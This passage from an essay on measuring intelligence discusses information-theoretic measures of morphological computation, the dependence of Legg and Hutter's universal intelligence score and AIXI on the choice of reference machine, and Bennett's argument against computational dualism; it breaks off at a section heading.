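MC_A = 1 − I(W';A|W) / log |W|

MC_W starts from 0 and rises with the world's influence, while MC_A starts from 1 and falls with the action's influence. If credit for a behaviour could be divided cleanly between the world and the action, the two measures would give the same value.

Suppose W and A are independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1. If W' = W, the world stays as it is whatever the controller does. Knowing A alone leaves W' completely uncertain, and learning W removes that uncertainty, so I(W';W|A) is 1 bit. I(W';A|W) is 0 because W already determines W'. Both scales therefore give 1, the maximum contribution from the body and surroundings. If W' = A, the controller's action fully determines the next state, so the two quantities swap values and both scales give 0.

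Now suppose that W' = W xor A, so W' is 1 when W and A differ and 0 when they are the same. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end can work like this. The position of one switch gives no information about whether the lamp is on, but the two positions together determine it. I(W';W|A) is therefore 1 bit, and so is I(W';A|W). But whether the lamp is on or off is only 1 bit of information, so the two contributions add up to twice what there was to explain. The scales now contradict each other, because MC_W is 1, which would mean that the world does everything, and MC_A is 0, which would mean that the controller does.

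The opposite problem arises when a controller reacts to the world in a fixed way. Let A be an exact copy of W, and let W' equal both. Once either W or A is known, the other adds no information about W', so both quantities are 0 and neither includes the bit. Zahedi and Ay illustrate this with a vehicle imagined by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, in which two light sensors connect crosswise to two motors so that the vehicle turns towards or away from a light. MC_W is 0 and MC_A is 1. The right answer depends on whether the wires count as a controller or as part of the body, which the measurements cannot determine.

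Zahedi and Ay also tested their measures on a simulated pendulum, using sensor readings instead of the full state of the world. A controller had to keep the pendulum turning clockwise at one revolution a second. It could adjust its push a hundred times a second, but it pushed only when the speed was wrong by more than a set threshold. With a high threshold and perfect sensors, the controller stopped pushing after about two seconds, and inertia kept the pendulum turning. The versions of MC_A were close to 1, as expected, but the versions of MC_W reached only about 0.54, partly because MC_W can reach 1 only if the speeds are spread evenly over all 30 bins the researchers sorted them into.

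With a threshold of zero, the controller corrected the pendulum at every opportunity. Zahedi and Ay expected no morphological computation, and MC_W was indeed close to 0. But MC_A was again close to 1, because the speed alone determined each push, so observing the push added no new information. Adding noise to the sensors helps separate the two influences, and any real robot has some noise. Zahedi and Ay concluded that neither measure was definitive.

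Even a perfect version would not measure intelligence. Zahedi and Ay say that their measures ignore how complex or how good a behaviour is. A passive walker sends no signals to its motors, so its MC_A is 1. A passive walker that falls over and a stone rolling down a ramp also have an MC_A of 1.

### What belongs to neither

Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh (2015), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop*, explain why adding I(W';W|A) and I(W';A|W) gives the wrong total. They divide the information that W and A together provide about W' into four parts: information unique to W, information unique to A, shared information available from either one, and synergistic information available only from both together. I(W';W|A) is the part unique to W plus the synergistic part, and I(W';A|W) is the part unique to A plus the synergistic part. Their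 sum therefore counts the synergistic part twice and omits the shared part.

| How the next state arises | I(W';W\|A) | I(W';A\|W) | Unique to W | Unique to A | Shared | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W' = W | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W' = A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| W' = W xor A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| W' = W, and A copies W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four parts now always add up to the right total. But ordinary information theory gives only three equations for the four unknowns, so researchers have to add a definition, and they have proposed several. Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh consider every possible system that has the same relation between W' and W and the same relation between W' and A. They define the part unique to W as the smallest value of I(W';W|A) among those systems. For the staircase lamp, each switch by itself looks unrelated to the lamp. The same two relations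 hold for three unrelated coins, for which I(W';W|A) is 0. The part unique to W is therefore 0, and the whole bit is synergistic.

The proposed measure of morphological computation is the part of the information about W' that is unique to W. A simulation tested it using a random controller and separate settings for the strength of the world's influence, the action's influence and their joint effect. With the joint setting at zero, there was little synergy, and the new measure nearly matched I(W';W|A). With the joint setting at 2, I(W';W|A) stayed positive even when the action had more influence than the world. It also rose as both separate influences vanished, leaving only the joint effect. The unique part did neither, which fits the idea that morphological computation is whatever we cannot attribute to a controller.

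This strictness makes the measure a poor way of dividing credit between body and controller. Suppose that W' matches W and A when they agree and is set by a coin toss when they disagree, so that the world and the controller have equal influence. Together, W and A provide half a bit of information about W'. By Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh's definition, about 0.19 of a bit is shared, 0.31 is synergistic, and nothing is unique to either, so the body and the controller both score zero even though they influence W' equally.

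The synergistic part is an interaction effect, like the 87 points that came from pairing Otto with his notebook. The decomposition measures its size but does not assign it to the body or the controller, and for the staircase lamp any such assignment would be arbitrary. These simulations use a world with only two states, so experiments are needed to find out whether real robots are more like the lamp or the first two rows of the table.

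### Do bodies compute?

Müller and Hoffmann (2017), in *What Is Morphological Computation?*, argue that, despite the term, a body part such as a walker's leg almost never does computation that a brain would otherwise have to do. On the account they adopt, a physical system computes only if someone or something uses it to solve an abstract problem. The user encodes the problem in the system's starting state, lets the system run, and decodes the answer from its final state. A slide rule computes in this sense, but a passive walker doesn't, because it produces walking rather than the answer to an abstract problem.

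Müller and Hoffmann make the same point about the gecko, which climbs smooth walls because tiny hairs on its feet get close enough to the surface for molecular attraction to hold it. A gecko with ordinary feet would fall off the wall however large its brain was, so the hairs aren't "offloading" computation from the brain, as people sometimes say of such bodies. Müller and Hoffmann also describe a robot gripper made from a bag of ground coffee. The bag flows around an object, and a pump then sucks out the air so that the grains lock in place. The gripper can hold a raw egg without sensing its shape. They say that bodies like these make control easier.

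Other bodies make perception easier. As a fly moves forward, objects at its side sweep across its eye faster than equally distant objects nearly straight ahead. The light-sensitive cells are closer together towards the front of the eye, in a pattern that cancels this difference, so the same simple motion-detecting circuit works everywhere in the eye. Otherwise, to judge distance, the fly's brain would have to correct for the direction of each object, using the sine of an angle. Müller and Hoffmann accept that this comes closer to computation, because the eye turns definite inputs into definite outputs that the brain uses. They still don't count it as computation, because the fly does not encode an abstract problem in its eye and read off the answer.

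The only examples Müller and Hoffmann accept as real computation come from physical reservoir computing. Researchers feed a signal into something soft and springy, such as a simulated network of masses and springs, and the signal spreads through it in complicated ways. They then train a simple readout to compute a weighted sum of measurements of the network. Such networks have reproduced the behaviour of several mathematical oscillators and generated leg movements for four different gaits. A silicone arm modelled on an octopus's has also worked as a reservoir in a tank of water. Müller and Hoffmann note that bodies are slow, noisy computers that also serve other functions, and that these demonstrations had yet to prove useful.

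The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski (2018) argues in *Morphological Computation* that their definition of computation excludes too little, because a sufficiently ingenious observer could match the successive states of almost any object to the steps of almost any program. Müller and Hoffmann partly answer this by refusing to count a match invented only after the event. Miłkowski also rejects their reason for excluding the fly's eye, which relies on a distinction between abstract and concrete problems. Alan Turing's codebreaking machinery solved a mathematical problem and a practical one at the same time, so the distinction seems of little use. Yet Miłkowski agrees that some supposed cases of morphological computation involve no computing, and that a good body sometimes makes a computation unnecessary instead of performing it. The disagreement therefore matters mainly for the eye and hardly affects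 the walker.

Hoffmann (2025), in *The body is not there to compute*, renews the argument in reply to researchers who want to use information theory to design robot bodies. Hoffmann argues that animals evolved nervous systems to compute, and bodies to survive by acting robustly on little energy. Hoffmann also doubts that information theory is the right tool, because it usually requires researchers to divide continuous movement into separate steps and categories, as Zahedi and Ay did when they sorted the pendulum's speeds into bins. McGeer instead explained the passive walker with ordinary equations of motion, and Hoffmann asks whether information theory could be used to describe such a machine, let alone to design one. To find a good controller, Hoffmann would reward success at the task directly and let the robot discover how to exploit its body.

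### Is a good body intelligent?

If Müller and Hoffmann are right about walkers and geckos, a functionalist has no reason to call those bodies intelligent. The passive walker isn't even an agent, because it receives no observations and chooses no actions. The fact that McGeer worked out its proportions isn't enough to credit him with whatever intelligence its walk displays, because people also design chess programs, and we don't usually conclude that only the programmer can play chess.

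A better reason to deny that the walker is intelligent is that it can cope with so little. Hoffmann and Pfeifer, who are enthusiasts for embodiment, describe its range as extremely narrow and say that versatile walking needs control. They think that body and brain work together. An enactivist could accept all this and reply that we should call this joint activity intelligent. The evidence from walkers fits that view but, like the success of Brooks's robot Allen, supports only the causal claim.

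Testers need to know whether they can still compare controllers when bodies matter so much. Müller and Hoffmann describe a study by Rückert and Neumann in which a simulated pendulum with four links had to keep its balance while something disturbed it. Rückert and Neumann varied the lengths of the links and the friction and stiffness of the joints, and trained new controllers for every version. Some bodies needed only simple controllers. Which body was best depended on the type of controller, so nobody could rank the bodies without first choosing a controller.

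The controllers were easier to rank, because those that could change their responses over time did much better than simple ones across the different bodies. Rückert and Neumann's results give no fixed percentage of the balancing that belongs to the controller, but this consistent ranking makes the controllers separable from their bodies in a weaker sense, at least for this task. Researchers trying to divide a test score between a language model and its harness can look for the same kind of consistency.

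## Does a universal intelligence score depend on the machine used to define it?

Rückert and Neumann compared controllers across a range of simulated bodies. Legg and Hutter extend this approach to compare agents across every environment that a computer could simulate, so nobody has to choose the tests. But infinitely many results can add up to a finite score only if some count for more than others. Legg and Hutter therefore weight each environment by its simplicity, which they measure on an abstract computer called the reference machine. A different reference machine gives different weights and can change how the agents rank.

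### Building the score

Legg and Hutter start with one agent in one environment, μ. The value of a policy π in that environment is the total reward it can expect, averaged over everything that chance might bring:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

A total like this needs a rule for weighing early rewards against late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Researchers often discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but a rate of 5% a round gives an agent little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards,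 and V always lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter combine the environments using Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler, and they want their score to reward the same preference for simpler rules.

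They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string needs a program about as long as itself. An environment μ has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit in its shortest program halves its weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and at 20 bits the weight is about a millionth.

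The universal intelligence score multiplies the agent's value in each environment by the environment's weight, and adds up the results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

On the reference machine, no valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1 and the score can't exceed 1. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case.

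Legg and Hutter argue that the score ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very badly, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that remembers which actions have paid off would score higher.

The weights should also reduce the influence of environments in which learning is a mistake. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes wins the note and saying no loses it, but anyone who says yes to the thirteenth gets shot. An agent that learns the pattern dies, while one that doesn't notice it may survive. The sum includes this game, but its program has to specify the exception for round 13. We would therefore expect the program to be longer than the one for the same game without a gun, and the game to count for less.

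### The reference machine is not the agent's computer

In Russell and Subramanian's formula, the machine M runs the agent's program, so a slow M can ruin the agent's score. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the reference machine runs programs for environments instead, and it is needed only to define how long those programs are. The agent enters this formula only as a policy, and the environment waits for each action.

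*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that the score takes no account of the agent's own computation. Legg and Hutter intend this. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They would even accept as intelligent an agent that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table. The score is therefore independent of hardware by definition, as long as the policy stays the same, but this means it ignores deadlines.

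A reference machine can determine how much each environment counts in the score, and it can also determine the initial beliefs of AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible and gives each one a probability according to the length of its program on the reference machine. It revises these probabilities as observations come in and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Bennett cites the results below in arguing against computational dualism, but they concern these weights and beliefs rather than the chips an agent runs on.

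### A constant that multiplies

The invariance theorem is the standard reason mathematicians don't worry about the choice of machine. If a new universal machine needs a c-bit translating program, or compiler, to imitate an old one, then anything with a 100-bit program on the old machine has a program of at most 100 + c bits on the new one. The same c applies to every string and environment, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable machines.

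But the score uses 2^(−K) rather than K itself, so adding c bits to K divides the weight by 2^c. A 10-bit compiler can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that if the weights on each machine are rescaled to add up to 1, the factor can reach 4^c, which is more than a million for 10 bits.

Much smaller differences can reverse a ranking. In the Two Coins Game, a player who always guesses 1 wins 50% of rounds with fair coins and 32% with coins that land heads 80% of the time. Suppose that a player who counts heads wins 49% and 64%, that these two versions of the game are the only environments in the sum, and that a policy's value is the share of rounds it wins. One reference machine has an instruction for biased coins, while the other needs six more bits to specify the bias.

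| Reference machine | Program for fair coins | Program for biased coins | Score of "always guess 1" | Score of the counting player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 10 bits | 12 bits | 0.000566 | 0.000635 |
| Without the instruction | 10 bits | 18 bits | 0.000490 | 0.000481 |

Both players play every round the same way, whichever machine is used to score them. The counting player ranks first on one machine and second on the other because the second machine gives the fair game 256 times as much weight as the biased one.

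Under the invariance theorem, the choice of reference machine matters less for prediction. A program that uses these weights to predict the next symbol in a computable sequence makes at most a constant multiple of the sequence's K in mistakes, however long the sequence runs. Changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, which matter less as the sequence gets longer. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists in this field prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. A universal intelligence score can't be machine-independent in this way, because it is a single number and the constant's effect on it never shrinks. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises a similar objection to a measure proposed by the AI researcher François Chollet, in which an "allegedly innocent additive constant" makes one of the main terms depend heavily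 on the programming language.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine is simple. Later work has shown that this expectation depends heavily on that condition.

### One environment can fix every score

Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009), proved that a suitable reference machine lets a single environment determine every agent's score almost completely. For any environment, one can build a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces that environment, and every other useful program consists of n + 1 zeros, for a chosen n, followed by its code on an ordinary machine. The new machine is still universal because it can do everything the ordinary one can.

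The chosen environment has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together weigh less than 2^(−n), which is below 0.001 when n = 10. An agent's score is then half its value in the chosen environment plus less than 0.001. If the chosen environment is chess and Deep Blue's value there is 0.9, Deep Blue scores about 0.45. The crude learner that Legg and Hutter ranked above Deep Blue might have a value of 0.1 in chess, which would give it a score of about 0.05.

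Besides being narrow, a test on one environment can fail to reward an agent for using what it observes. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) shows that in a deterministic environment, an agent that ignores all its observations can match any deterministic agent by repeating the actions that agent takes there. On a machine built by Hibbard's method around such an environment, a fixed list of actions would score within 0.001 of the best agent.

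### Heaven, hell and dogma

Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) extended the problem to AIXI, which by definition has the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. Hutter, who devised AIXI and helped devise the score, describes the paper's results as "entirely negative".

They rest on the fact that we can shrink all the weights in any full set by the same factor and give the freed weight to any computable environment we choose. Every environment still has some weight, so the result still counts as universal and corresponds to some universal machine.

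Consider an environment in which the agent's first action decides everything. Action α leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 in every round forever, and action β leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter give this environment a weight of 0.999 and share the remaining 0.001 among all environments in their old proportions. (They discount later rewards so that even an endless run of 1s has a total value of 1.) Suppose that an agent with an old score of 0.9 happens to start with β. Its new score is

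0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009

An agent with an old score of 0.1 that starts with α now gets

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.9991

Any agent that is certain to start with α scores above 0.999, and any agent that is certain to start with β scores below 0.001, whatever it does afterward. Neither agent could have known which action was right, because it had observed nothing that would help it choose.

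Leike and Hutter's Corollary 14 shows that the choice of reference machine can make AIXI fail. Given an AIXI built on one machine, they define the measure with another, chosen so that AIXI's first action leads to hell and all others lead to heaven. AIXI's score then falls as close to 0 as we like, while an agent that starts with any other action scores close to 1.

In Corollary 13, Leike and Hutter keep the measure fixed but give AIXI what they call a dogmatic prior (a prior is a set of starting beliefs). They choose any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows that policy. The first time the agent does anything else, its rewards stop forever. They give this environment nearly all of the prior's weight.

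Suppose AIXI begins 99% sure that it is in the dogmatic environment and gives the other 1% to the ordinary mixture. As long as it follows the policy, the dogmatic environment and the mixture make identical predictions, so nothing it observes can change the 99%. It expects disobedience to earn nothing in the dogmatic environment and at most a perfect result under the mixture, so disobeying is worth no more than about 0.01. AIXI therefore obeys for as long as it expects more than that from following the policy. It reasons correctly from its beliefs, but it never takes the action that would show them to be wrong.

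The policy can be very bad. Leike and Hutter describe a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 otherwise, and a policy that gets only every third bit right. An AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior would follow this policy and average 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2. To prove Corollary 13, they choose a policy whose score is close to the minimum. The worst possible agent is a version of AIXI that minimizes reward instead of maximizing it. This agent is uncomputable, but a program can copy its first actions from a table. If the table is long enough, later rewards are too heavily discounted to matter. An AIXI that is dogmatic about this policy scores almost as badly as the reward-minimizing agent on the original measure.

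Corollary 15 uses the dogmatic prior to define the intelligence measure. AIXI has the highest score on any measure that shares its reference machine, and an AIXI with a dogmatic prior follows a given policy as long as the rewards are significant, so that policy must score almost as highly as AIXI. Every computable policy, including one that does nothing, is therefore nearly the most intelligent possible under some reference machine.

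These failures arise because the agent has to act. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it can correct its mistaken beliefs, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting, because an agent that values early rewards more than late ones loses too much by exploring for long, and so keeps its initial bias.

### Ranking agents without weights

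Pareto optimality needs no weights, and therefore no reference machine, but it can't rank agents. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI meets this definition, and Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy does.

A clever policy cannot do at least as well as a foolish one in every computable environment and better in some. To do better anywhere, it must act differently from the foolish policy after some sequence of events. Leike and Hutter define an environment that reproduces these events, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what the foolish policy does, and 0 forever if it does anything else. The foolish policy does better there. This environment is computable however complicated the policies are, because its program only needs to store a finite list of events and one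 action.

The choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking of any two agents whose choices ever make a difference to their rewards. Some environment favours the first agent, and another favours the second. We can build a reference machine that gives nearly all the weight to either environment, and the agent favoured there will rank first.

Equal weights would not be neutral either. When Hibbard gave the same weight to all finite environments of the same size that never return to an earlier state, every agent got the same score, because environments where the past is a good guide to the future are offset by others where it misleads. A useful score has to favour environments that an agent can learn about, and people can disagree about which those are. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure performance over many environments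 but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Hibbard suggested that long programs might deserve more weight than short ones, because programs in this measure serve as questions rather than answers, and longer ones pose harder questions.

Alexander tries to avoid numerical weights by having each environment vote for the agent that earns more reward in it. A mathematical object called an ultrafilter specifies which sets of environments are large enough to win. Kenneth Arrow's theorem implies that any such system satisfying certain reasonable conditions has a dictator, a single environment whose vote always decides the result, unless there are infinitely many environments. Mathematicians can prove that ultrafilters without a dictator exist, but can't construct a concrete example. Different ultrafilters also give different rankings, so someone would still have to choose one.

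### Looking for a natural machine

One reply is that Hibbard's machine and the dogmatic one are obviously rigged, and that the score should be defined using a simple, natural machine instead. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the machine's number of states and symbols. Hibbard proposes an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, because numbers describe so much of the physical world.

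A "natural" universal machine is hard to define precisely. Leike and Hutter describe how the physicist Markus Müller tried, by imagining a process that hops at random between universal machines and is more likely to make a hop when the compiler is shorter. The machines visited most often would have counted as natural if the hopping settled into a stable pattern, but Müller proved that no such pattern exists.

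Another idea is to average over all universal machines. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that, for prediction, such averages give exactly the same class of priors as single universal machines. There are infinitely many machines, so we have to weight them too, and choosing those weights amounts to choosing a machine. Young's system can adjust its weights as it learns from data, which helps a predictor but doesn't tell a tester which weights to start with.

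A tester could instead require that a proposed machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other using a short program, called a compiler. Neither machine should then be able to give strange environments much more weight than the other does. Leike and Hutter calculated how strict this rule would have to be. A dogmatic machine needs only −log₂ ε bits to imitate an ordinary one, where ε is the expected reward below which the agent stops obeying. For ε = 0.001, that is about 10 bits, hardly more than one character of ordinary text. The compiler that lets the ordinary machine imitate the dogmatic one has to describe the dogmatic policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description. A limit tight enough to exclude dogmatic machines would also exclude many harmless ones, and it would still require a standard machine to measure from.

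Researchers could agree on a reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people can converge on because it stands out. The paper is about learning, where such an agreement keeps the hidden constants small. For an intelligence score, it would let researchers compare their results. But the scores would still depend on the chosen machine, because a different one can change how the agents rank, not just shift every score by the same amount.

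Adding exploration can help AIXI overcome a bad choice of reference machine, but it doesn't stop the intelligence score from depending on that choice. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp deliberately explores from time to time, and on average over time its performance approaches the best possible whichever reference machine supplied its starting beliefs. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard, because BayesExp has to try actions it considers very likely to be disastrous, and because an agent can meet the standard by falling into a trap, where the best possible performance is poor and easily achieved. Corollary 14 also still applies to agents that explore, since a tester who knows an agent's first action can make that action lead to hell.

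### Two practical tests

The theorems prove that bad reference machines exist, but they don't show how much the choice matters among machines that weren't designed to distort the scores. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for evidence in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* by turning the formula into a working test. They used BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added a ninth that writes a random value. They generated environments by writing programs at random. Short programs are more likely to come up by chance than long ones, so the sampling supplies the weights without anyone having to calculate K. The first bit of each program determines whether the rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

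Legg and Veness tested five learning agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. The simplest agent, Freq, recorded the average reward for each action and ignored observations. Three others used versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. The most advanced, MC-AIXI, is a computable approximation of AIXI. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the order the researchers expected, with Freq last and MC-AIXI first. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI no longer came first, because it learns slowly, but the other four kept their order.

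The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, swapped the positions of the reward and the observation, or allowed the environments more computing time. These are small changes to one machine. Legg and Veness expect that a machine resembling the list-based language Lisp would favour agents that are good with lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour agents that are good with logical rules. They admit that they tried only one reference machine, but are somewhat reassured that it was the first one they tried.

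*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) compares three machines that differ more, all of them language models. The test asks an AI model to continue a sequence, such as the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols. To measure a sequence's difficulty, the researcher searches for the shortest hint in ordinary English that enables the reference model to continue it. A hint's length is measured in bits, and it is greater when the reference model gives the hint's words a lower probability, given the sequence. The difficulty is this length plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the reference model uses. With Qwen3-14B as the reference model, difficulty had a correlation of −0.79 with the success of twelve other models.

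Hernández-Orallo also fitted a curve to each model's results. For some of the models, the table gives the difficulty, in bits, at which expected success falls to two thirds.

| Model tested | Qwen3-14B as reference | Qwen3-8B as reference | Phi-4 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 129 | 194 | 125 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 119 | 176 | 128 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 116 | 167 | 130 |
| GPT-5-nano | 88 | 127 | 82 |
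| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69 | 88 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59 | 89 | 71 |

The scores depend on the reference machine, since GPT-5.6-sol gets 194 bits with one and 125 with another. The ranking varies less, and the top three models beat the bottom three on every machine, usually by a wide margin. But GPT-5.6-sol comes first with either Qwen model as the reference and third with Phi-4, and the bottom two models also swap places. Some of this may be chance, because each reference model could certify only 32 to 51 sequences, and not all the same ones.

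The test is limited evidence about universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter criticised its predecessor, the C-test, because continuing a sequence involves no actions that change what happens next. It therefore involves none of the choices that ruin a dogmatic AIXI. All three reference models have also learned from human text, so they probably agree more than three arbitrary universal machines would. Hernández-Orallo defends this bias as convenient because it makes the difficulties meaningful to people, and notes that a tester could use reference models from other languages and cultures. Among these three, changing the reference machine reordered models with similar scores but never put a weak model above a strong one.

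## Does software have any intelligence apart from the hardware that runs it?

A reference machine affects only an agent's beliefs and the weighting of the tests. An AI program also needs a real computer to run on, and Bennett thinks this is enough to show that software has no intelligence of its own. The case against computational dualism, Bennett's name for treating software as a mind separate from its hardware, has six steps:

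1. A program, f₁, does nothing by itself. An interpreter, f₂, turns it into behaviour, f₂(f₁).
2. The world, f₃, decides whether that behaviour succeeds, so success is f₃(f₂(f₁)).
3. A different interpreter can turn the same program into different behaviour and so change whether it succeeds.
4. A claim about how well f₁ performs is therefore subjective unless it also specifies f₂.
5. AIXI is an example, because Leike and Hutter proved that its standing as the most intelligent agent depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine.
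6. Intelligence therefore belongs to the whole system, and a theory of it has to describe software, hardware and world together.

*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* defines f₂ as a function that takes a program and gives a behaviour, and f₃ as one that takes a behaviour and gives 1 for success or 0 for failure. A computer can therefore affect a program's success only by changing the program's behaviour.

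### Does a different computer change the behaviour?

A program does nothing until something runs it. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score already accounts for this, because it rates the policy f₂(f₁) that results when the interpreter f₂ runs the program f₁, not the program alone. The program "return 3/2" gives 1 in Python 2 and 1.5 in Python 3, so it would count as two different policies.

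People often call a program intelligent without mentioning an interpreter. Bennett is right that such a claim is incomplete, but that doesn't make it subjective. Whether "10" is more than five depends on whether the numeral is decimal or binary, but the question has a right answer once we know the base. Similarly, programmers write for a particular version of a language, whose rules determine what the program should do.

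Computer makers try hard to make different machines follow the same rules. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, explains that a chip's instruction set specifies every operation the chip can carry out, and that programs ultimately consist of these operations. Two chips with the same instruction set can differ in speed, size and internal design and still run the same code with the same results. Bennett's argument requires that hardware changes behaviour, but it shows only that this is possible.

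In *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) concedes that software is a convenient abstraction for standardised applications on standardised hardware, but thinks it becomes more of a problem when an agent interacts with the world. That is true if the agent has limited time to respond. If it can take as long as it needs, two computers that run the same program faithfully and receive the same camera picture will send the same command to a robot's motors.

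### What the AIXI theorems are about

Bennett quotes Leike and Hutter's remark that "AIXI is the most intelligent policy if it uses the same UTM", meaning the same universal Turing machine that the intelligence score uses. AIXI takes only its starting beliefs from this machine, so changing the machine produces a different policy rather than running the same program on a different computer.

In Bennett's notation, changing the score's own reference machine changes the mixture of worlds f₃ but not f₂. AIXI is uncomputable, so no program behaves exactly as it does, and it could not be f₁ in any case. Leike and Hutter define it directly as a policy.

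In the thesis, Bennett calls the Turing machine an interpreter because it decodes the programs that AIXI uses as guesses about the world. For example, the interpreter could be a programming language with a built-in instruction for the Fibonacci sequence, which would make that sequence look simpler than it does in other languages. This can bias an agent that prefers simple hypotheses, but the bias belongs to the agent's design, because copying a computable approximation of AIXI to another computer also copies its preferred language.

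Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence measures the length of the environments' programs, not the agent's, although the thesis also says the score favours agents whose behaviour has a short description. The theorems provide no evidence that an agent's hardware affects its intelligence.

### Is it dualism?

Descartes held that mind and body were different substances that interacted through the pineal gland in the brain. Bennett says that AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine. The classic objection to Descartes was that nobody could explain how something non-physical moves a physical body. Software doesn't have this problem, because engineers can trace how the charges stored in a memory chip switch the transistors in a processor.

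Bennett similarly says that "software is nothing more than the configuration of hardware", and a functionalist can agree. Bennett adds, correctly, that two computers identical down to the last bit must have the same software. This is compatible with functionalism, which claims only that two physically different computers can have the same software too.

Measuring something separately doesn't imply that it exists separately. Doctors measure blood pressure without supposing that there could be pressure without blood. Bennett may be criticizing the belief that a program could exist without hardware, but few AI researchers hold that belief, and nobody needs to hold it to give a program a score.

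### Limited time, memory and energy

The argument is much stronger when resources are limited. Bennett adopts the AI researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and adds that a system that needs more resources to perform equally well is, other things equal, less intelligent. Hardware can then affect a system's intelligence without changing any of its answers.

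Deadlines are the most familiar example of hardware limiting software, because a slow computer may give its answer too late to be useful. Memory is also a limit. Universal Turing machines can all imitate one another because their tapes are unlimited, but a program that needs 100 gigabytes of memory won't fit in a computer with 80, even if that computer follows every instruction correctly.

When energy is limited, changing the chip can even reverse the ranking of two programs. Suppose that programs P and Q answer questions equally well, that neither program's answers depend on the chip, and that each gets a battery holding 6,000 joules. On one chip, P uses 100 joules per answer and Q uses 200, so P gives 60 answers and Q gives 30. On a second chip, which is inefficient at the arithmetic that P relies on, P uses 600 joules per answer and Q uses 300, so P gives 10 answers and Q gives 20.

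Real differences can be about this large. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 online services that run the same language model, gpt-oss-120B. The slowest produced 248 tokens a second and the fastest 2,988. Estimated energy per correct answer ranged from 6.2 to 38.4 joules. The energy estimates are based on public figures such as the chips' rated power, because the researchers couldn't take measurements inside the data centres.

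This version of the argument establishes that a program has no single score for performance on a budget. Russell and Subramanian's formula, which scores a program on a particular machine in a particular environment, is the right one here. But a program can still have measurable properties of its own. Suppose each answer from P takes one block of arithmetic and each answer from Q takes one block of memory access. The first chip uses 100 joules for the arithmetic and 200 for the memory access, and the second uses 600 and 300. A tester who knows which operations each program needs and how much energy each chip uses for them can predict all four results without running anything. The interaction effect is large, but it comes from facts about the programs and facts about the chips that people can find out separately.

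### A circuit that used more than its wiring

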